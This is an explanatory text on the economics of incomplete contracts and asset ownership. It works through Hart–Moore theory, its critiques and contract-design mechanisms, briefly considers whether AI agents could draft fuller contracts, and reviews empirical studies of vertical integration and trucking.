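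The chef, the skipper and the tycoon can line up in six ways. In the original example, where only the chef invests, the chef adds either 240 or nothing when joining the line. The last column shows an invented variation in which the tycoon owns the yacht but any substitute skipper would be worse, so the chef and the tycoon could produce only 180 without the original skipper.

| Order | Skipper owns | Tycoon owns | Tycoon owns, substitute is worse |
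|---|---|---|---|
| Chef, skipper, tycoon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chef, tycoon, skipper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skipper, chef, tycoon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skipper, tycoon, chef | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Tycoon, chef, skipper | 0 | 240 | 180 |
| Tycoon, skipper, chef | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Chef's average | 80 | 120 | 110 |

In the last case the tycoon also gets 110 and the skipper gets 20. The chef still trains, since 110 is more than the training costs. The line is only a way of calculating the shares. Nobody joins in sequence, and all three end up working together. With two people, the rule gives the same split as the 1986 model.

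### Which assets belong together, and with whom

Hart and Moore assume that adding a person or an asset to a group never lowers the return on anyone's extra investment. Everybody then invests too little, as in Hart's simplified two-party model. They also assume that one person's investment never makes another's less worthwhile. Under these assumptions, a change of ownership is an improvement if it raises some people's return on extra investment and lowers nobody's.

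Assets are strictly complementary if they are unproductive unless used together. Hart and Moore's examples are a lock and its key, a railway's track and its trains, and a list of clients' names and the list of their addresses. Such assets should have the same owner. Someone who owns only the lock cannot use it without the key's owner, so giving the lock to the key's owner does not weaken the first person's incentive to invest, and everyone else then needs to reach an agreement with one owner instead of two. This reasoning does not determine who the owner should be.

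A person is indispensable to an asset if, without that person, the asset has no effect on the return on anyone else's investment. An indispensable person should own the asset, because the others have to reach agreement with that person anyway, and a different owner would be one more party to satisfy. Comparing the importance of each side's investment settled most of the two-party cases, but it is not enough here, because a crucial trading partner may be the best owner without investing anything, as the tycoon was. If everyone is indispensable to every asset, ownership makes no difference, because nothing works until they all agree.

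Joint vetoes are usually a mistake. Suppose the chef and the skipper must both approve any use of the yacht. If they disagree, neither can use it, so the yacht improves nobody's disagreement payoff. Removing the skipper's veto would strengthen the chef's position and leave the skipper's unchanged, since he already needed the chef's approval to sail. The number of vetoes also matters for AI agents, because the deployer, the provider and the platform may each be able to stop an agent from using an account.

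The case against vetoes depends on people investing in their own skills. If two people build a machine together to sell it, a sole owner would keep the whole price and the other would have no reason to help. Hart and Moore accept that joint ownership may be better in this case, since the two would split the proceeds.

Some assets depend on a group of skilled people but can do without a few of them. If it takes more than half of the group to make the asset useful, each member should have one vote and the majority should decide. The majority then doesn't have to pay for the agreement of a minority that could not have used the asset on its own. Hart and Moore offer this as a possible explanation for partnerships and for worker or consumer cooperatives.

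Owners who share an asset need not have equal votes. An oil pipeline may serve several refineries that are useless without it. If the refiners' investments matter and the pipeline operator's do not, the refiners should share control, and those whose investments matter more should have more votes. Oil companies do own some pipelines jointly, in shares linked to how much each company uses the pipeline. That fits the model if the heaviest users also make the most important investments, which Hart and Moore assume but do not measure.

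Someone who invests nothing and is easy to replace should have no control, because bargaining with one more person leaves less for those who do invest. Assets that gain nothing from being used together should have separate owners for the same reason. But an outsider can sometimes help to balance incentives. Suppose two people need the same machine but not each other. If one of them owns it, the owner keeps the full return on any extra investment they make, while the other person keeps half the return on theirs. If the two share control with an outsider and decide by majority vote, each keeps two-thirds. Tossing a coin for the machine after both have invested is better still, because each can expect to keep three-quarters.

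These results help show why firms neither split into single machines nor merge into one giant company. Hart explains that highly complementary assets set a firm's minimum size. As the firm grows, the manager at the centre matters less to the work at its edges, and central ownership there eventually only adds another party to bargain with.

### What a takeover does to employees

Suppose the power plant's owner buys the coal mine. One of the mine's engineers could learn to sort coal better, but the skill is useless without access to the mine. Before the sale, she needed both owners' cooperation to get access to both businesses. Now the plant's owner alone can give her that access, which encourages her to learn. But she may also depend on the mine's old manager, who no longer controls the mine. If so, she needs two people's cooperation for work that used to require only one person's.

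In an invented example, her training adds 90 if both managers and both businesses take part, and 60 if she has only the mine and its manager. Before the sale, Hart and Moore's formulas give her a third of the 90 and a sixth of the 60, for a total of 40. After the sale, she still gets a third of the 90, but the sixth applies to what her training would add with the plant's owner and both businesses but without the old manager. If the old manager is easy to replace, that amount is also 90, and her total rises to 45. If the old manager is irreplaceable, the amount is zero, and her total falls to 30.

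The plant's own workers do better, at least if nobody else's investment changes, because the owner they already deal with can now give them access to the mine as well.

A takeover can also change how much other firms invest. If a firm buys from two competing suppliers and they merge, it can no longer turn to one supplier when it can't agree with the other, so it has less reason to invest in the relationship. But if the firm could do little with either supplier alone, a merger gives it more reason to invest, because it has one fewer party to bargain with.

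### When the rules give the wrong answer

Hart and Moore point out that their advice could be reversed if people tended to invest too much. Hold-up would then be useful, and it might be better to split up complementary assets or keep them away from indispensable people.

Their advice can also fail when people choose what kind of skill to learn. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chef can learn either of two cuisines at no cost. The first suits the skipper's itinerary and yields 240 with all three people but only 60 without the skipper. The second yields 220 with all three and 180 without the skipper. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef gets a third of the three-person total under either choice, so he picks the first cuisine. If the tycoon owns it, the chef gets that third plus a sixth of what he and the tycoon could produce without the skipper. The first cuisine would then bring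 him 80 + 10 = 90 and the second about 73 + 30 = 103, so he picks the second, although it yields less in total. The skipper is therefore the better owner, even though only the tycoon is indispensable.

Hart and Moore assume that bargaining always succeeds. They suggest that their results would be much the same if each agreement had a small chance of failing, because it would then be better to need fewer agreements. In *Markets, Contracts, or Firms*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025) include inefficient bargaining in the model and allow contracts to assign control over labour as well as over assets.

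#### Losing an asset and working harder

Another objection concerns how the parties bargain. Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, found that losing an asset may increase the loser's incentive to invest. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does Asset Ownership Always Motivate Managers*, traced the difference from the 1990 model to whether people can earn money elsewhere while they negotiate. If they can, the model's results hold, but if taking another job ends the negotiations for good, the results can be very different.

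Under the outside-option principle, two patient bargainers divide the total equally unless one of them has an alternative worth more than half. That person then gets exactly what the alternative is worth, and the other gets the rest. A less valuable alternative doesn't change the split, because a threat to leave for good is credible only if leaving is better than staying.

*Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) applies both bargaining rules to a version of the yacht example with only a chef and a skipper. The skipper can spend 11 researching charts, which raises revenue from 80 to 100. If the two part, whoever owns the yacht can still run an inferior cruise. It would earn the chef 50, or the skipper 60 if he has done the research and 50 if he hasn't. Without the yacht, either would earn 20 elsewhere.

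| Bargaining rule | Owner | Skipper gets without research | Skipper gets with research | Skipper's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative plus half the gain from agreeing | Skipper | 55 | 70 | 15 |
| Alternative plus half the gain from agreeing | Chef | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Outside-option principle | Skipper | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Outside-option principle | Chef | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Under the first rule, the skipper does the research only if he owns the yacht, but under the outside-option principle, he does it only if the chef owns it. This is because if he owns it, he gets what the inferior cruise would pay, and research adds only 10 to that. If the chef owns it, she gets a fixed 50 and he keeps the rest, including the full 20 that his research adds.

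This undermines other advice besides giving investors their assets. *Does Asset Ownership Always Motivate Managers* also includes cases in which strictly complementary assets should have separate owners and cases in which independent assets should have the same owner.

The 1999 paper then shows how the original result can return. Suppose the skipper also has the keel altered so that the yacht can enter more ports, which raises his cost to 16. If the two part, the new keel is worth 10 to whoever owns the yacht. If the chef owns it, her alternative rises from 50 to 60, and the skipper gains only 10 by investing, which is less than his cost. If he owns it, his own alternative rises from 50 to 70, so he gains 20 and invests. De Meza and Lockwood's *Spillovers, investment incentives and the property rights theory of the firm* (2004) likewise finds that ownership need not discourage investment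 when the asset's owner can keep part of what someone else invested.

Anyone applying the 1990 results should therefore find out whether the parties can keep earning elsewhere while they negotiate, and how much of an investment stays in the asset when the investor leaves. If most of it stays, the case for giving the asset to the investor is stronger.

### Power without ownership

Hart and Moore doubt that a boss could have any authority in a firm without non-human assets. Rajan and Zingales argue in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that access to a critical resource can also give people power, and that it may motivate them better than ownership does. One reason is that power from access depends more on making the right investment, while an owner has power even after making the wrong one. Ownership can also discourage people from specialising, since an owner who adapts an asset to one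 relationship may reduce its value elsewhere. Their theory also allows a role for ownership by a third party, which Hart and Moore's 1990 model largely rules out.

The critical resource may be something nobody can buy. Rajan and Zingales give the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*. Institutional investors who had grown worried about the agency tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. They had become used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him.

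Rajan and Zingales conclude that the directors should have paid attention earlier to who reported to whom and who saw which clients. The directors could then have tied staff and clients to the agency instead of to one man. Ownership lets a board make such arrangements, but the board still has to make them.

### Why firms own the assets

In Hart and Moore's model, only individual people own assets, so Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objects that it can explain why people own assets but not why firms do. Taken literally, the model implies that each asset should stand alone, so that it can be assigned in whatever way gives individuals the best incentives. In reality, firms own nearly all the productive assets they use, and employees rarely own any.

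His own explanation is that controlling many assets lets a firm set the terms on which people work with them. He compares the firm to an island economy where the chief executive makes the rules. This control is useful when performance is hard to measure and one person's contract affects how others behave, because the firm can adjust everyone's incentives together. But one firm should not own everything, because the freedom to leave motivates people and limits the abuse of power.

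Twenty-five years after the 1986 paper, Holmström judged in *Grossman-Hart (1986) as a Theory of Markets* that it explained more about markets than about firms. He considers it the first theory to explain directly why separate ownership is valuable: independent owners can refuse to trade and go elsewhere. He also accepts that complementary assets are one reason for a firm to own what its workers use, so his earlier objection applies mainly to assets that would be useful separately.

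Hart later accepted part of the criticism, acknowledging with Holmstrom in *A Theory of Firm Scope* (2002) that the theory seems to describe owner-managed firms better than large companies. When two large companies merge, the chief executives who make the key decisions often own little of either company before or after the deal. The model also leaves out hierarchy and delegation, because it assigns only the right to walk away with particular assets.

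## Whether a better contract could replace ownership

Before choosing an owner, it makes sense to ask whether the parties could write a fuller contract instead. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) lists the usual obstacles: a court may not be able to check what both parties know, the parties may not be able to foresee or describe what will matter, and writing it all down may cost too much.

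Even a very crude contract can achieve a lot. Hart imagines one that leaves out the quantity, quality and price of the coal. It specifies only that the power plant will make an offer when the time comes, that the mine may accept or refuse, and that the mine must pay a heavy penalty if it makes a counteroffer. When the plant needs low-ash coal, it offers slightly more than the cost of digging it. The mine's manager can threaten to refuse, but at the deadline the mine is better off with a small profit than with none. The plant gets nearly all the gain, so it is willing to build next door without owning the mine.

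But this contract gives the manager no reason to improve the mine. The plant can see her costs, so if she cuts the cost of the coal from 80 to 60, it lowers its offer by 20. Owning the mine would protect her, because she could sell the cheaper coal elsewhere. A contract that rewarded her directly for lower costs would also protect her, but a court couldn't enforce it because it can't see her costs.

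### Writing a contract about payoffs

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that fully rational parties could get round both problems. They start from the foresight that the property-rights models already assume. A manager deciding how much to invest has to know what each investment might pay and how likely each result is. Someone who can work that out, they argue, can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. The procedure has four steps:

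1. Before investing, the parties list the payoffs that might arise and number them. Option 3, for example, might be worth 100 to the plant and cost the mine 60. Nobody says yet what kind of coal option 3 is.
2. They agree which option to carry out in each case, and at what price.
3. Once the situation is clear, one party states which real actions are possible and which number belongs to each.
4. The other party accepts this or challenges it. Penalties make it unprofitable to lie and unprofitable to challenge the truth.

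Their simplest example uses little of this machinery. Suppose, with invented figures, that the right kind of coal will be worth 100 to the plant, any other kind will be worth nothing, and the right kind costs 60 to dig. The contract lets the mine name a kind of coal when the time comes, and the plant either accepts it and pays 100 or refuses it and pays nothing. The mine earns money only by naming the right kind, so it names that kind. The plant makes no profit on the coal, but the mine can compensate it with a payment at the start.

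If a court can't check the payoffs, the parties also need a way to test whether reports are honest. Hart describes one for the mine. Suppose a manager who owned the mine could earn 50 minus half her costs by selling elsewhere. A contract can give her the same reward without ownership if she announces her cost and the plant pays her 50 plus half that figure. If her true cost is 60, she receives 80 and keeps 20. If it is 80, she receives 90 and keeps 10, so she has the same reason to look for savings as an owner would.

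She would do better still by claiming a cost of 80 when it is really 60, so the plant can challenge her by naming a lower figure. She must then pay a third party a fine, here 50, and decide whether to supply the coal at a price halfway between the two figures. If she supplies it, she must have been lying, because she would lose money at that price if her claim were true, and the third party pays the plant 50. If she refuses, the challenge has failed and the plant pays the third party 50. In the table, her true cost is 60 and the coal is worth 100 to the plant.

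| Manager announces | Plant's response | Manager ends up with | Plant ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Accepts | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | Accepts | 30 | 10 |
| 80 | Challenges, naming 60 | −40 | 80 |
| 60 | Challenges, naming 40 | −50 | −50 |

The manager knows that a challenge benefits the plant if she has lied and hurts it otherwise, so she tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

A contract of this kind can even do better than ownership. In Maskin's version, the seller does research that raises the good's value to the buyer, v, and the buyer develops an input that lowers the seller's cost, c. Both announce what they know, under threat of challenge, and the price is v + c + k, where k is a constant chosen in advance. The seller has v + k left after paying the cost, and the buyer has −c − k left after paying the price. With v = 100, c = 60 and k = −80, the price is 80 and each side has 20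 left to cover its investment. Each side gets the full gain from its own investment, because the seller keeps each extra dollar of value and the buyer keeps each dollar of saved cost. Both therefore invest the right amount, which two investors in the 1986 model generally do not.

Maskin and Tirole also address the objection that nobody would want to list every possible action, even afterwards. They add an opening round in which one party proposes a single action and the other can accept it, so the long procedure serves only as a threat.

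Maskin and Tirole's result holds only under certain conditions. For instance, a court must be able to check afterwards whether an action is possible, and the ideal contract must not depend on details that affect nobody's payoff. In their example, a worker produces a blue widget by working and a red one by shirking, and nobody cares about the colour. If the parties could foresee the colours, they could pay for blue widgets only, and the worker would run no risk. If they couldn't, pay would have to depend on quality, which is partly luck. Maskin and Tirole say that virtually all the incomplete-contract models they know of satisfy their conditions.

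None of this was meant to show that ownership is unimportant in practice. Maskin and Tirole accept that the costs of writing contracts matter, but they object that the models don't explain why. In a survey, Tirole (1999) argued that complete-contract methods might still explain ownership and authority.

### If the parties can tear up the contract

The simple coal contract fails if the parties can renegotiate. The plant could refuse the right coal at 100 and then propose a new deal. If they split the gain of 40 equally, the new price would be 80, so the plant would always refuse at first.

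Renegotiation also undermines the fines. If the manager received the plant's fine for a failed challenge, she would refuse to supply the coal even when the plant had caught her lying, so the fine goes to a third party. But just before the plant pays it, the plant and the manager would both gain by cancelling the fine and sharing the money. If the manager's share is large enough, she again has a reason to make a valid challenge fail.

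Hart and Moore's *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1999) and a paper by Ilya Segal from the same year used this weakness to defend the theory. Both assume that the parties cannot stop themselves from renegotiating and that the number of possible situations is vast. In these models, Maskin explains, the parties do as well with no contract as with the clever procedures, so ownership has a purpose again.

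Maskin and Tirole doubt that rational people would be so helpless. The parties could register the contract publicly and carry out the procedure in front of an arbitrator. They could also include a clause that lets either party collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second, secret contract. Each would be tempted to inform on the other, so neither would sign a secret contract. Hart pointed out to them that the parties might get round this by trading through a middleman.

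Their other answer relies on people's dislike of risk. Suppose that a party whose challenge fails must toss a coin, and either pays the other side a huge sum or receives the same sum from it. The average payment is zero, so an opponent who doesn't mind risk gains nothing by making the challenge fail. A challenger who does mind risk will dread the toss, and the parties can increase that dread as much as they like by raising the sum. Maskin suggests that a computer could draw the result as soon as the challenge fails, leaving no time to renegotiate. The two might still agree beforehand to cancel the toss, but a false challenger would have to pay the other side to agree, and would still regret the challenge if the sum at stake were big enough.

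Hart concedes that the defence needs strong assumptions, with which he does "not feel very comfortable". Both parties must be indifferent to risk, be unable to use a third party, and always be able to renegotiate after any procedure has ended. Maskin and Tirole's argument seems logically stronger, since even a mild dislike of risk restores their result.

### If the parties are slightly unsure

The procedures also work only if both sides know the facts and know that the other side knows them. Suppose the plant's estimate of the mine's cost is very occasionally wrong. The plant estimates 60, and the mine's manager announces 80. If the plant knew that she always told the truth, it would conclude that its own estimate was wrong and wouldn't challenge her. But then she could safely lie, so even a tiny chance of error rules out complete honesty.

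Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, proved a stronger result about a well-known procedure by Moore and Rafael Repullo, on which Maskin modelled his own. Arbitrarily small doubts can stop the Moore and Repullo procedure from producing even approximately truthful announcements. They also showed that a wide class of multi-stage procedures has a similar weakness, because small doubts can add a bad outcome that nobody has a reason to depart from. They suggest that good alternatives outside the deal can help when the parties have different information, and that owning an asset is one way to have one. This is a reason for ownership even if the parties can describe the future.

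How damaging this is depends on which doubts are realistic. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that the 2012 result allows for very general doubts, whereas people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else. It therefore considers only a narrower class of doubts. The manager of a mine presumably knows her own costs. But both sides may be unsure how valuable a new product will be, and people most often need to leave a contract open in such cases.

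### Why Hart gave up on full rationality

Hart gives more weight to the fact that nobody seems to write such contracts. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a procedure like Maskin and Tirole's, and of few contracts that assign bargaining power directly. He doubts that the reason is judges' failure to understand them, because there are many clever judges, and eighteen years after the 1999 paper he saw no sign that courts were moving toward such contracts. Maskin doesn't claim that his procedure resembles anything in use, though he thinks that auctions and options often follow similar logic. He considers it an unsolved question why nobody has come up with institutions that perform as well.

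Hart concluded that people are not fully rational in the way the procedures require. Experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses, support this conclusion. A rational responder should accept any positive amount, but people often turn down low offers, and proposers usually offer much more than the minimum. If a power plant offered one cent above the cost of the coal, the mine's manager might therefore refuse, or might supply the coal resentfully.

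Hart and Moore built a new theory around this resentment in 2008. In their account, people bargain over a contract while they can still choose among many partners, so they accept its terms as fair. The contract later becomes the reference point for what each side feels entitled to. If it leaves a decision to one party, the other hopes for the best result the contract allows. A disappointed party does the job less well without breaking the contract, which they call shading. A seller might deliver slightly worse work, and a buyer might withhold information that would make the seller's job easier.

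Hart illustrates this with a good worth 20 to the buyer. It will cost the seller either 10 or 16, and both will know the cost before they trade, but a court won't. The seller has no money to pay the buyer at the start. The buyer can offer a rigid contract that fixes the price at 10, so that they trade only if the cost is 10. Or the buyer can offer a flexible contract that lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16, so that they always trade.

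Under the flexible contract, the buyer pays 16 if the cost is high and 10 if it is low. In the low-cost case, the seller knows that the buyer could have paid 16, and feels cheated of 6. The seller then shades enough to cost the buyer a fraction θ of that, or 6θ. Paying more doesn't help, because each extra dollar reduces the shading by less than a dollar. If the probability of a high cost is π, the buyer's expected gain is:

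- Rigid contract: 10(1 − π)
- Flexible contract: (10 − 6θ)(1 − π) + 4π

The rigid contract is better if 6θ(1 − π) is greater than 4π. Suppose θ is one half and the probability of a high cost is 20%. The rigid contract then brings the buyer 8 and the flexible one 6.4, although the flexible one would bring 8.8 if nobody shaded. The buyer therefore knowingly chooses a contract that will sometimes prevent a worthwhile trade. With this θ, the flexible contract is better only when the probability of a high cost is above about 43%.

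### Testing the new theory

Hart tested the theory with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder in a laboratory experiment published in 2011. Students played buyers and sellers, and each buyer met two sellers who competed for a contract. The buyer first chose between a rigid and a flexible contract. An auction then set the price in the rigid contract, or the lowest price allowed in the flexible one. The price started at 10 and rose every second until a seller accepted, usually at close to 10. A random draw then determined the seller's cost, and a buyer with a flexible contract chose a price of up to 16. Finally, the seller could shade, which cost the seller a little and the buyer a lot. The students repeated this several times with new partners.

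Buyers often chose the rigid contract, and it earned them more than the flexible one. If sellers were purely selfish, buyers should always have chosen the flexible contract, because shading cost the seller money and a selfish seller would never do it. Buyers with flexible contracts paid more than 10 when the cost was low, but sellers still shaded a significant amount. Sellers with rigid contracts rarely shaded, even though the buyer kept almost the whole gain. This is good evidence that people judge a price partly by what the contract would have allowed. It is weaker evidence about who should own an asset, because the experiment didn't vary ownership.

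In a later experiment, the three of them let buyers send a message at the start explaining how they would set the price in each case. This made the flexible contract work better, but buyers still faced a trade-off between flexible and rigid contracts. Allowing renegotiation improved the rigid contract relative to the flexible one, because the parties could agree on a new price if the cost was high. In a somewhat different setting, Jordi Brandts and colleagues let people talk freely after signing, and flexible contracts did better than rigid ones. So it may help to agree on how someone will use their discretion, even if nobody can specify each decision.

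Peter Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, describes a paper by Hart and Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka which argues that parties leave some gaps on purpose, even ones they could easily fill, because a contract's terms affect what people feel entitled to. On this view, an extra clause can do harm. The terms of an earlier contract can also affect what people feel entitled to in a later one. If conditions have changed a great deal, Hart explains, the old terms may make a new agreement harder to reach.

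Ownership still matters in the new theory, but for different reasons. Bargaining may now fail, so the parties may have to fall back on their own assets instead of only threatening to. Ownership also affects how much there is to gain from a deal, and therefore how much each side can feel cheated of. Hart and Moore use the same reasoning to explain why it may be best to fix an employee's pay in advance and let the employer choose only the tasks, because the two sides can then resent only that choice.

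Moore admits that after twenty-five years economists still had no watertight explanation of why contracts are incomplete. He would like the theory to depend less on investments and more on bad decisions made after the contract is signed, as in an older model by Grossman and Hart that he is fond of. In that model, the contract sets one price if the parties trade and another if they don't, and they cannot renegotiate. Suppose the difference between the two prices is 50. If both must agree, they trade only when the good is worth more than 50 to the buyer and costs the seller less than 50, so they miss a good trade when the value is 70 and the cost is 60. If the buyer is in control, that trade goes ahead, but so does a bad one with a value of 55 and a cost of 65. The best arrangement depends on which mistakes are more likely. Control matters in this model even though nobody invests anything,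 because someone has to decide whether to trade.

### Rights that are costly to measure

Even a contract that covered everything might not make ownership irrelevant. Foss and Foss (1999), in *Understanding Ownership*, object that property-rights theory treats courts inconsistently, since it assumes they enforce ownership perfectly but cannot enforce many contract terms. In practice, ownership and contract terms can both be hard to prove. They add that someone who rents or uses an asset can often take more from it than the contract allows, because nobody finds it worthwhile to check.

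A rental contract may specify how to drive a car, for example, but careless driving is easier and the damage is hard to detect afterwards. The rental company can check its cars more often or hire someone to do it, but customers pay for the checking and for the expected damage either way. Careful drivers therefore have a reason to own a car that is unrelated to hold-up, since owning lets them avoid paying for other people's carelessness.

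Including these costs can reverse the theory's advice. Suppose A and B must work together on a machine, and only A can invest in special skills. According to the standard theory, A should own the machine. But suppose B's work with it is complicated, so A would have to spend a lot on checking whether B treats it carefully, while A's work is routine and easy to check. B may then be the better owner, because B would look after their own machine without supervision, but only if the saving on supervision is greater than the loss from A's weaker incentive to invest.

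This disagreement is partly about what "complete" means. Foss and Foss call a contract complete if the parties can specify their plans in advance, even if a court could never establish what happened. Grossman and Hart would count careful handling that nobody can prove as something the contract fails to cover. Under either definition, someone choosing an owner should ask who can damage the asset without anyone noticing, as well as whose investment needs protection.

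### Could AI write the missing clauses?

A retailer who tells an AI agent to "grow sales" could ask an AI system to draft rules for every offer, price cut and request for customer data that might come up. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, considers whether this could make nearly complete contracts possible. He relies on *Contractibility Design*, a paper by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry. It separates the front-end costs of foreseeing situations and writing precise terms for them from the back-end costs of gathering evidence and proving that someone broke the contract.

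The paper found that even tiny front-end costs make it best to leave a contract vague, however much money is at stake, while back-end costs alone do not. Rinehart explains this with a contract that grades performance as acceptable, good, very good and so on. Whoever adds a grade has to distinguish it from all the others. Ten grades make 45 pairs to tell apart, and twenty make 190, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of grades. But the benefit of each new grade becomes very small, because it affects only a narrow range of cases. Back-end costs don't grow this way, since the parties pay to verify only what happens.

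Rinehart expects contracts to become more precise if the paper is right, because AI systems can draft clauses and identify unusual cases at almost no extra cost. But the same result implies that contracts will remain incomplete as long as drafting costs anything. He adds that there may be computational limits to listing every possibility.

Proving a breach is a harder problem to solve. Rinehart doubts that data logs, model weights or an AI system's explanation of its own behaviour would satisfy a court. AI systems also behave somewhat unpredictably, which makes it harder to tell an accident from a deliberate breach. A clause such as "accept a bulk discount only if the stock will probably sell" is easy to write, but the retailer would struggle to prove afterwards that the AI agent had judged the odds badly.

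The law may also get in the way. Every American state forbids people who aren't lawyers from drafting legal documents for others, and courts have ruled against the online service LegalZoom for answering specific questions about contract terms. Rinehart thinks an AI agent that negotiates and drafts a supply contract would break these rules. He is less certain about two AI agents that settle terms between themselves, because people may write their own contracts without a lawyer, but he suspects a court would throw out the result. No court had considered either case when he wrote.

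Easier drafting therefore makes it much less work to write contingencies into a contract and somewhat easier to foresee them. It does little about facts a court can't check, careless use nobody notices, or the resentment a badly chosen clause can cause. The retailer can sensibly write down a spending limit or a ban on sharing the customer list, because the account's records will show whether the AI agent kept to it. For decisions that depend on judgement, such as whether to accept the wholesaler's triple order, the retailer still has to choose who decides.

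## What field data and experiments show about who owns what

In theory, who gets control should depend on whose investment would suffer more under the wrong owner. A direct test would measure how much an extra dollar of each side's investment earns under each possible owner, then check whether actual ownership matches the theory. Hardly anyone can do this, because the investments that matter are the ones a court can't verify, and an outside researcher usually knows even less about them than a court would. Researchers also can't observe the returns under an owner the parties rejected.

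Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as an industry's spending on research. Grossman and Hart's insurance figures have the same weakness.

### Why evidence of hold-up is not enough

Economists have studied integration in many industries, including power plants, aluminium refineries and car making. *Vertical Integration and Technology* (Acemoglu, Griffith and colleagues, 2010) notes that most of these studies set out to test transaction-cost theory, the approach of Williamson and of Klein and colleagues. That theory predicts that firms will merge more often when more money is exposed to hold-up, and extensive evidence supports this prediction. But *On the Transaction Cost Determinants of Vertical Integration* (Whinston, 2003) concluded that this evidence "sheds little light" on the property-rights theory.

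Both theories start from hold-up. But in the property-rights theory, the best owner depends on whose investment is exposed, not on the total amount exposed, so a study that measures only the total can't test this prediction.

Most data also don't distinguish a plant that has bought a mine from a mine that has bought a plant. Both count as integrated, although the theory treats them as opposites. A researcher who doesn't know which firm is in charge can fit the theory to almost any pattern afterwards. Lafontaine and Slade note in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007) that reviews of the evidence have often dealt with one theory at a time. This makes it easy to count the same correlation as support for each theory.

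### British manufacturers and their suppliers

Acemoglu and colleagues looked for a prediction on which the two theories differ. The property-rights theory predicts that manufacturers will own their suppliers more often when the manufacturer's technology matters a great deal, and less often when the supplier's does. Transaction-cost theory can explain the first effect but not the second.

They used records of 46,392 British manufacturing firms with at least twenty employees, from 1996 to 2001. For each product a firm made and each input that product needed, they checked whether the firm also owned a plant in the industry that supplies the input. It did in about 1% of the almost three million combinations. They measured the importance of technology by each industry's research and development (R&D) spending as a share of the value it added.

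Manufacturers owned a supplying plant more often when their own industry did more R&D, and less often when the supplier's industry did. For an average input, which makes up 1% of costs, an increase of one standard deviation in R&D changed the probability of ownership by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. For an input that makes up about 20% of costs, the same increase in the manufacturer's industry raised the probability by 1.4 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in the supplier's industry lowered it by almost 2 points.

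Acemoglu and colleagues put a 20% share at the 90th percentile of inputs. That can't be right if the average share is 1%, because the top tenth of inputs alone would bring the average to at least 2%. The larger effects must apply to fewer inputs than the researchers suggest.

The pattern mostly held when they compared different products within the same firm, although the manufacturer's R&D then mattered only for inputs that made up a large share of costs. They also tried to rule out that ownership was driving R&D by predicting British R&D from investment in the same industries in America, and this confirmed the two main effects. When they applied the same method to the role of cost shares, the estimates became erratic, and in one version the effect of the manufacturer's R&D changed sign. They describe their results as correlations.

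The supplier's effect is also less regular than the main result suggests. A simple comparison of supplying industries with high and low R&D shows almost no difference in ownership, and Acemoglu and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the uneven pattern behind this. Another theory is that firms merge to protect their intellectual property. This could explain why the two effects have opposite signs, but not why they grow with the input's share of costs.

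The records also don't show who controls whom. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that manufacturers control suppliers, because earlier research had mostly covered that case. If many of the firms were suppliers that had bought their customers, the theory would predict the reverse of the study's results.

### Trucks before and after on-board computers

In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard studied American trucking, where a gap in the contract partly closed. Some drivers own their trucks, and others drive a truck that belongs to the carrier, the business that arranges the deliveries. A driver who speeds and then takes long breaks wears out the engine, and carriers used to have little way of knowing when this happened. Drivers who own their trucks, known as owner-operators, pay for that wear, so they have a reason to drive carefully.

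But the carrier's dispatcher also has to find a load for the return trip, often when the truck is already close to its destination. An owner-operator can refuse the load and drive away, so the dispatcher may put less effort into finding good return loads, and the driver may waste time looking for other loads to bargain with.

Ownership in 1987 matched this trade-off. Owner-operators drove 21% of the trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, where careless driving is easiest, and 12% of those that usually worked 50 to 200 miles away. Among the long-distance trucks, they drove 29% of those with trailers that seldom carry a return load, such as log or livestock trailers, and 21% of the rest.

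On-board computers then began to record how fast drivers went and how hard they accelerated and braked. Almost no trucks had one in 1987, but by 1992 almost 35% of company-driven trucks on journeys of 500 miles or more did. Carriers could now check how their employees drove, so there was less reason for drivers to own the trucks, and the trouble over return loads remained.

Baker and Hubbard used government surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. Because the surveys didn't follow the same trucks, Baker and Hubbard compared narrow segments of the industry, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans based in California. Driver ownership fell most in the segments where computers spread most. A rise of 20 percentage points in the use of computers was associated with an 8% fall in the share of owner-operators, or 15% on long hauls. The 8% fall would account for slightly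 more than a quarter of the actual drop, from 14.6% of trucks to 10.1%.

Two other results support their explanation. The link between computers and ownership was stronger for trailers that can usually carry a load on the return trip, where driver ownership causes the most trouble. Trucks with computers also used less fuel, and the difference was greater for company drivers than for owner-operators, who already had a reason to drive well.

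Carriers didn't install the computers at random, though, so the result may reflect something else that changed in the same segments. The relationship was reversed on short hauls, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to a bias from grouping trucks together. Their main estimates use only the 426 segments that had both kinds of driver in both years. When they included all 3,676 segments in a simpler analysis, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. They had expected this because nearly half of the segments had no owner-operators in either year, so the share there could not fall.

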